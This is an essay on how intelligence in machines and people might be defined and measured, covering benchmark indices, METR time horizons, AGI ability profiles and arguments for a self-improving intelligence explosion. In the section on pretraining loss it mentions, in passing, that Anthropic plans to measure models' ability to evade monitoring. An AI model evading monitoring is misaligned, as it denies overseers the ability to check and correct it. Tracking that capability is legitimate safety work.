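Efficiency also depends on what counts as a resource. Kurzweil gave natural selection an IQ "infinitesimally greater than zero", and Yudkowsky put its intelligence at zero, because it is so slow and wasteful. But a commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource only if one could have used it for a different goal. It would then make no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal, because the agent has no other goal to save resources for. By this argument, the many organisms that die young are a waste only to an engineer who has other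 uses for the time and material.

For a language model, the rating depends on whether the examiner counts the energy used in training, and on how many tasks that energy is spread over. Suppose training takes 50 million kilowatt-hours and the model then performs ten billion tasks. Training adds 0.005 kilowatt-hours to each task if the examiner spreads it over all of them, but 50 million if the examiner assigns it all to one. The examiner faces the same choice with a person's schooling, but a person performs far fewer than ten billion tasks.

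Organisations have a different problem. Groups of people often combine their abilities badly. *New report*, a post summarising a longer study by Yudkowsky, gives the example of Kasparov's chess victory over "The World", a team of thousands who chose their moves by online vote.

Groups do better at forecasting. Suppose one employee gives rain a probability of 80 percent, another gives it 20 percent, and it rains. Their penalties are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, an average of 1.32. If the organisation averages the two forecasts, its forecast is 50 percent and its penalty is 1 bit. The penalty for the averaged forecast is never higher than the average of the members' penalties.

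Measures of breadth depend on how the examiner weights the tasks. Chollet shows how specialised people are with the problem of finding a route through a set of points on a map. People are good at finding a short route, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than a very simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. An examiner who gave enough weight to tasks like finding the longest route could rank that program above a person.

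### The same facts, different winners

A machine can therefore be ahead of a person on one definition and behind on another, even if everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose both attempt 80 problems in algebra and 20 in practical planning. The machine solves 76 of the algebra problems and 4 of the planning problems, takes two hours and uses 40 kilowatt-hours. The person solves 32 of the algebra problems and 18 of the planning problems, and takes 50 hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 1 kilowatt-hour in that time.

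| Measure | Machine | Person | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 80 | 50 | Machine |
| Average of the two success rates | 57.5% | 65% | Person |
| Problems solved per hour | 40 | 1 | Machine |
| Problems solved per kilowatt-hour | 2 | 50 | Person |

Two readers could accept every figure here and still disagree about which of the two systems is more intelligent. Repeating the test would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what to measure. They could easily agree on a narrower question, such as which system to use for algebra due this evening.

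### Whose intelligence is in the table?

The look-up table causes a deeper disagreement about whether results should be measured at all. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls the possibility of memorised answers the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, makes this argument with a machine now known as Blockhead. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The machine takes each reply from a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

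Block argues that a machine programmed by people would still have its own intelligence if it had its own ways of learning and solving problems, just as a child's intelligence is the child's even if skilful parents helped to produce it. He attributes the table's intelligence to its programmers because, if it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that very pun.

His other example is a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with White in one game and Black in the other, and copies each opponent's moves to the other board. He is sure to score one point out of two, because he must either draw both games or win one and lose the other. He plays as well as a grandmaster if judged by results alone.

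Legg and Hutter answered that they care only about what a machine can do. Part of their conflict with Block comes from using the word "intelligent" differently. Block uses it to mean having thought or reason at all, and explicitly not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. So a lookup table could achieve a great deal, as Legg and Hutter maintain, without thinking.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* rules out only certain kinds of process, so machines needn't think as people do to count as intelligent. Block would accept Martians whose minds work quite differently. But he admits he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing the lookup table lacks, which makes his view hard to apply to borderline cases. Language models have memorised a lot of text, but they have also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. By Block's reasoning, those solutions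 can't be mere echoes, because no programmer or author had thought of them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion. It agrees that his machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, examiners could in principle detect the table without looking inside the machine, and a definition based on behaviour could survive Block's objection.

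### One quantity or several?

The definitions might be competing measures of one thing, or they might measure different things that share a name. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish a realist and a pluralist view of this question.

*Intelligence realism* holds that intelligence is the same computational process in all systems, that science can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Intelligence pluralism* holds that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that we can understand each process only in its own environment, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

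Few researchers state either view outright, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer researchers' views from their methods. Many hold a mixture of the two. For example, someone may believe in a single process but test each ability separately because no universal test is feasible yet.

The two views lead researchers to build and test different things:

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One general model for many tasks | Specialised models, for instance of how people infer each other's goals |
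| Tests | Many tasks combined into one score | A separate test for each ability, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs |
| Larger models improve at many tasks | A general ability is growing | Developers are getting better at the benchmarks they chose |
| A model fails at planning | More training or a missing component could fix it | The model works in a fundamentally different way from people |

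Oldenburg and colleagues' classification doesn't always fit. They place Chollet's puzzles on the realist side because the test gives one overall score. But Chollet rejects a universal scale of intelligence and ties every measurement to a chosen range of tasks, which is half of what pluralists want.

The best argument for realism is that different systems can solve the same problem by different means. Ants and people navigate differently, but both need to find a good path despite uncertainty, and we can ask how well each does. Realists add that physics has universal laws despite the great variety of phenomena it explains. Language models also provide some support, because developers train them largely to predict text and they become good at programming, law and mathematics. This is easier to explain if those subjects draw on some common ability, though it tells us little about whether ants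 share that ability.

Pluralists can also cite the ants. A desert ant keeps track of how far it has walked and in which directions, and calculates a direct route home. This works very well on featureless ground, but in a forest full of obstacles an animal does much better by remembering landmarks. Nobody can say which animal navigates better overall without deciding how much weight to give each environment. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same difficulty, because the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking. This is the strongest argument for pluralism, and it seems to me decisive against any ranking said to need no weights.

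Pluralists go further and deny that ants and people face the same problem. They regard "path planning" as a category that human observers impose on the ant. This is less convincing, because an ant that can't find its nest dies whatever we call the problem, and a biologist can release two species in the same arena and count how many get home. Oldenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that if any way of coping that works counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists compare other properties, such as how dangerous, efficient or innovative a system is relative to particular others.

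### What would show that there is one quantity

Different kinds of thermometer ranked temperatures alike, which was good evidence that they measured a single quantity. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers work by the expansion of different substances, and their readings differed slightly between the freezing and boiling points of water. But they agreed on which of two baths was hotter, including baths not used to calibrate them.

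Researchers could look for the same kind of agreement about intelligence. One team might count bits of optimisation in engineering tasks, another might count the actions needed to master unfamiliar games, and a third might score forecasts. Each team would fix its tasks and weights in advance, then all three would test the same systems, which none had seen before. If the rankings kept agreeing, realism would become much more plausible.

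The systems compared would have to differ widely in design, because a company that spends more on its next model usually improves its data, training and engineering all at once, and the model may then get better at everything even if the abilities involved are separate. Correlations between AI systems' test scores are therefore weak evidence of a general ability by themselves, and Thomson's explanation of *g* as a mixture of many small abilities could apply to them too. It would be more informative to train a system in one field and see whether it improves in unrelated ones. Realists should expect some of the improvement to spread, while pluralists should expect most of it to stay in the trained field.

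Another check is to put two systems with incompatible goals in the same world and see which goal comes about. If capability falls on a single scale, and system A reliably beats B and B reliably beats C, then A should also beat C. A cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, would count against a single scale. The systems would need equal resources, or the result would partly reflect which one had more.

The disagreements in the table of eight systems don't refute realism. Several of the cases are extreme, and philosophers and computer scientists devised some of them as counterexamples to a definition. Mercury thermometers also fail below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, but that doesn't show that temperature is several things. Persistent disagreement about ordinary cases would be more serious. If two carefully built measures kept ranking people and language models in opposite orders, even with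 the same tasks and resources, researchers would have good reason to report two scores instead of one.

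## What do current tests show about machines and people?

Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence or skill-acquisition efficiency of a leading AI model, so researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and count the successes. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and soon becomes too easy. To track models for longer and across a wider range, researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, or test each of a list of human abilities separately.

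### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It resembles item response theory, with which psychologists estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time:

score(m, b) = σ[α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

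C(m) is the capability of model *m*, D(b) is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α(b) is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If α(b) is 2, a model scores 73 percent when its capability is half a unit above the difficulty, and 88 percent when it is one unit above.

A computer calculates which model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

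The formula depends only on the difference between capability C and difficulty D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Neither does halving them all and doubling every slope. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which is 66 percent more. If they had put the zero ten units lower, the figures would be 11.60 and 12.65, a difference of 9 percent.

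Comparisons of differences are unaffected by such changes. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 wherever the zero is set. The equal steps that make this look like an interval scale come from the assumed S-shaped curve. Each extra unit multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it may not add the same amount of useful ability. A higher score is therefore evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better it is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale.

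The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. Their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

The index is closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than to the other formal definitions, since it combines success over many tasks and ignores the resources used to achieve it. But its tasks are ones that people thought worth testing, and unlike theirs, it gives simple tasks no extra weight. It also includes no human scores. A model that gains ten points has outperformed earlier models, but somebody would have to test people on the same benchmarks to find out whether it has outperformed them too.

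Epoch AI publishes the index rescaled to larger numbers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate indices for the two subjects, Astra has a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads it in software engineering by 167 to 164. Astra's overall lead of two points is small compared with the likely error. For example, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, a score of 154 with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

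### When prediction and performance disagree

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. The loss is essentially the average penalty, −log *p*, over many pieces of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each piece. Of the measures in regular use, it is the closest to a measure of intelligence as prediction. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

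Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing that company's losses and listing the drawbacks of the measure. The main one is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for good results. Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, does register these gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures for four OpenAI models:

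| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but ranks third on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

So two definitions of intelligence can rank ordinary commercial models differently, and showing this doesn't require look-up tables or other thought experiments. But the loss is for the model before reinforcement learning, so we cannot infer from it how well the finished o3 would forecast an election or a football result.

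Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. According to oaoage, a company could change its measured loss by changing how it trains or how it formats the test text. A limit might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic intends to combine several measures, including overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable.

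### How long would it take a person?

The nonprofit METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the resulting measure, the *50 percent time horizon*, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task, in human time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

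P(success) = σ[β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)]

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same as the capability index's, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A model with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.8 should succeed at 83 percent of one-hour tasks and 17 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times out of five, is about 72 minutes.

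The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

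The human times also come from people who are new to the code or project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who knew the project well would be faster. Because the horizon is based on successful human attempts, it doesn't measure the task length at which people start to fail, so there is no human horizon to compare with a model's.

The measure resembles optimisation power. Yudkowsky's score rises by one bit when a blind guesser would need twice as many tries, and log₂ *h* rises by one when a person would need twice as long. METR has in effect replaced chance with human effort, which is much easier to observe than a baseline distribution. Neither measure counts the resources the machine uses.

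### Tasks that became too short

METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where the model's success rate falls to 50 percent, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. It enlarged its collection in January, but even the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models failed (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in total, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours.

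The effect was clear with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The lower limit was fairly informative, since a much weaker model could not have done that, but the upper limit was not, because a model with a 60-hour horizon might have produced similar results. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

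Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100. She also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful at such lengths, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts that each take days, whereas debugging a single failing test can't be usefully divided. For a similar reason, METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. If most long projects can be divided to some degree, a machine that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length. A colleague of Cotra's suggested instead measuring how long a team would need.

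*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, because METR could not pay people to do all of the longer tasks.

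An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined how uncertainty in the human times affects these figures. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but the analysis did not test for this.

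*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined whether the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. The analysis covered 228 tasks and 26 models and dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Hours are therefore not a ratio scale for capability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

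### A profile in place of a total

Neither an index nor a horizon reveals which human abilities a machine lacks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to list them. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from decades of test scores. It has ten abilities worth 10 points each, and they scored two models on it:

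| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for separate abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5, from August 2025, got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with the same scores would be an excellent student who forgot every conversation when it ended. Developers partly compensate by giving a model very long texts to work from or a searchable store of notes, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as ways around the missing ability.

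The total depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. If storing memories counted for half and the other nine shared the rest, GPT-5 would score 32 percent. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, it would score zero because one of them is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) makes the related criticism that a plain average allows strength in one ability to compensate for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could reach 90 percent and still be crippled by amnesia.

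A list of abilities drawn from human test scores may also have gaps. Psychologists find abilities by looking at how people differ, so an ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree barely shows up in their data, and a machine might lack it. Sühr and colleagues' objection to IQ tests also applies here, since a question that measures reasoning in people may measure something else in a language model.

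The scale's ceiling matters most when comparing machines with people, because the scale can show that a machine has caught up with people but not that it has passed them. GPT-5 got the maximum of 10 for mathematics because it reached the level of a well-educated adult, and a model that proved a famous conjecture would get the same score.

Google DeepMind proposed a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Its ten faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Under the proposed procedure, testers give a system unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and find where the system falls among them. The framework came without scores for any model. Google also offered $200,000 in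 prizes for new tests of five faculties for which good tests were scarce: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Comparing a system with the whole range of human results is better than comparing it with one imagined adult, because it can show that the system beats, say, 70 percent of people at planning. Like IQ, however, this method cannot measure how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

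Neither profile approximates any of the formal definitions. Both descend from the lists of faculties that Haggerty and other psychologists wrote a century ago, although the scores for learning and for storing memories overlap with what Chollet wants to measure.

### Is there a *g* for machines?

AI models' abilities are correlated with one another, as people's are. Principal components analysis, which looks for the few combinations of scores that explain most of the differences, allows a direct comparison with Spearman's *g*. Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham ran one in 2025 on almost the same data as theirs, and that two components accounted for most of the variation. The first roughly matched general capability as measured by Ho and colleagues' index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" after a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at coding and weak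 at vision and mathematics.

So there is a common factor, but it needn't have the same cause as the human one. Among children aged four to sixteen, those with larger feet have larger vocabularies, because older children have both, and the correlation nearly vanishes among children of the same age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages. The AI data mix small models with large ones and old with new, so part of the common factor is bound to reflect size and age. The models are also not independent, since many come from the same few companies and share methods and data.

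The human and AI factors also differ in what they predict outside the tests. IQ predicts school results, and the AI factor has one comparable success. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the typical single benchmark explained 62 percent. Their equation puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, close to METR's own figure. This is fair evidence that two teams with different methods were measuring something in common. But both relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, so the common element may be only a model's success at such problems.

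### Proofs and judgement

Machines are furthest ahead of people where a computer can check the answer. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and that Epoch AI considered the tier exhausted. Very few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of these problems outside their own speciality.

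The answers to those problems were already known, but machines have since solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods, unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

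These results are the clearest case of machines surpassing people, but none of the practical measures can capture them properly. A profile only measures ability up to the level of an educated adult. METR's scale requires a human completion time, which doesn't exist for a problem that no person has solved.

Results are much weaker where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models had to design a new test of AI systems that METR's researchers could use in their own work, and the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the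 bar" for models a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, and people have to mark them, so it can't yet estimate a trend as it does for software.

Companies' records of their own work support the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such records with horizons projected from capability indices. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80 percent reliability horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projected horizons are 41 times as long for Google, or roughly 6 hours, and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly 9 hours.

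Part of that gap may come from the projections, since Naam compares observed results with extrapolated ones. Employees also set tasks that depend on knowledge of the company, while METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer can do them. But models without that knowledge are at a disadvantage in real work too, and METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. A time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is therefore no reason to expect a model to complete a week of ordinary office work.

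*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar trial, in which Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

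## Does any measure imply that machine intelligence will rise past ours?

Tests measure only machines that already exist, so the prediction that machines will overtake people in every area, and then improve ever faster, depends on arguments about how machine intelligence will grow. Several of these arguments use a definition as a premise, and a convenient definition can make a premise true without any evidence about machines.

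### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the best-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In outline:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
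4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind.

Premise 1 is a definition, and step 3 follows from it and premise 2. Good didn't have to show that intelligent machines are skilled at engineering, because his definition of ultraintelligence requires that skill. Under other definitions, step 3 needs evidence, because a machine could make superb forecasts or master unfamiliar games in very few moves and still be unable to design anything.

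Step 4 goes beyond the definition. The first round of improvement is plausible, since people built the machine and it designs machines better than they do. But the gains might shrink with each round. If people build a machine that scores 100 on some scale, it might build one that scores 105, which might build one that scores 107, and the series might never get past 110. The definition also doesn't imply that anybody will build the first machine. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would before the end of the twentieth century.

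### Chalmers and the capacity that improves itself

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for anything above the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a machine at least as far above that person as the person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
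3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

He adds "absent defeaters" throughout, which allows for disasters and for people who decide not to go ahead.

For premise 2, Chalmers relies on what he calls extendible methods. People already produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't adjust that method to get a cleverer child each time. He expects whoever produces AI to use a method they can improve, such as a learning process that works better with more computing power.

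Premise 3 depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent. After 25 generations, the latest machine is nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first. But if each percentage gain is half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

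Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are unlikely to stop the process early. He points out that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed. But this is one favourable case from a new field. Someone as able as Turing who joined a mature field might improve it by only a fraction of a percent.

The talk of percentages also assumes a ratio scale of intelligence, which nobody has. Chalmers recognises that his argument assumes intelligence is a single measurable thing, so he offers a version without that assumption. This version assumes that some capacity G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. G might be skill at programming AI systems. It also assumes that a capacity H that we care about, such as skill at medical research, tends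 to rise with G. If both assumptions hold, G will explode and H will rise with it.

This is an improvement because it no longer matters whether G deserves to be called intelligence. "Self-amplifying" is still only a definition, and it proves nothing until somebody finds a capacity that fits it. The link between G and H must also hold far outside the range in which anyone has observed it. There is some reason to doubt that it will, since current models have improved much faster at programming and mathematics than at tasks that require judgement. "Proportionately" also still needs a scale, although a reasonable one may be easier to find for a narrow skill.

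### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the question of speed as an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

dI/dt = D/R

Here *I* is a system's intelligence, *D* is the design effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is its recalcitrance. If a team applies 10 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 5 units of effort, intelligence rises by 2 units a year. The equation is true by definition, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort each unit of improvement takes, so all the predictions come from assumptions about how *D* and *R* change.

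In the early stages people supply most of the effort. Bostrom is most interested in what happens once the system supplies most of it, so that *D* grows in proportion to *I*. Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 0.1 a year:

| Recalcitrance | Equation | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | dI/dt = 0.1I | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = 0.1I² | 2 | 10 | Infinite |
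| Rises with I | dI/dt = 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is hyperbolic and *I* becomes infinite after ten years, a *finite-time singularity*. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, it offsets the extra effort and *I* grows at a constant rate. Bostrom thought rapid growth was more likely than slow growth, partly because a nearly complete system might lack only one insight.

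The results also depend on the unit of intelligence. If the machine in the hyperbolic case is measured by J = 1 − 1/I instead of I, its score rises by exactly 0.1 every year, from 0 at the start to 1 after ten years. Both scales rank machines in the same order, but the singularity appears only on the first. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit of intelligence, so it changes with the scale too. Falling recalcitrance is therefore a fact about engineering only if somebody has justified the unit.

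Universal intelligence, like *J*, cannot exceed 1, so a singularity in Bostrom's sense is impossible on that scale, however quickly machines improve. At most, their scores could approach 1 quickly.

Bostrom calls design effort, *D*, "optimization power", which invites confusion with Yudkowsky's measure of results in bits. A company that employs a thousand engineers for a year and gets nowhere has put in a great deal of effort but produced zero bits, while a lucky beginner may produce many bits with hardly any effort. Bits are a candidate for measuring *I*, the result, but recalcitrance looks very different on that scale. In a blind search, each extra bit doubles the number of tries needed, so reaching 20 bits takes about a thousand times as much effort as reaching 10. Intelligent designers don't search blindly, but how far they escape this doubling is an empirical question.

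### Optimisation and past accelerations

Growth has accelerated before. Hanson estimates that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 30 million years, that the human population then doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers and every 900 years among farmers, and that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. If another jump of similar size followed, the world economy might double in weeks or months.

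Yudkowsky tried to explain such jumps by changes in the optimising process itself. Natural selection improved organisms for billions of years, while its own method changed only rarely, as when sexual reproduction arose. People accumulated knowledge much faster but could not redesign their brains. A machine that could rewrite its own program would improve its own optimising process, so Yudkowsky expects it to produce a far larger jump than farming or industry did.

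*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange that followed. Hanson inferred from Yudkowsky's account that the greatest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and smaller ones still with everything else. He found little support for this. The arrival of humans, farming and industry shortened the doubling time by factors of very roughly 120, 280 and 60, so human culture does not stand out.

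Yudkowsky replied that it had not occurred to him to derive such a prediction, and asked what a "capability growth rate" was supposed to measure. The question was fair, because Hanson's series moves from brain size to the number of people to economic output, and a factor of 120 in one of these need not be comparable with a factor of 60 in another. But the same problem weakens Yudkowsky's own explanation of the jumps, which relies on optimisation power. Nobody can count the bits of optimisation that farming produced, so historical data can't refute that explanation.

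Hanson also looked for past cases of tools that improve tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that would keep its best inventions to itself and use them to invent better ones, until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools don't seem to have made even his own team radically more productive. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

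Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term. In Engelbart's laboratory, the same people still had to think of the next invention after they built a better computer mouse, whereas a better AI model can help to think of it. This makes machines a more promising case for self-improvement than a mouse, but the size of the effect has to be measured and can't be inferred from history. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about whether machines will overtake people than their debate suggests. Much of their dispute was about whether one small project could race ahead of everyone else.

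### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), attacks the assumption that a self-improving machine's intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures.
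- Progress in one part of a system is wasted if another part holds it up.
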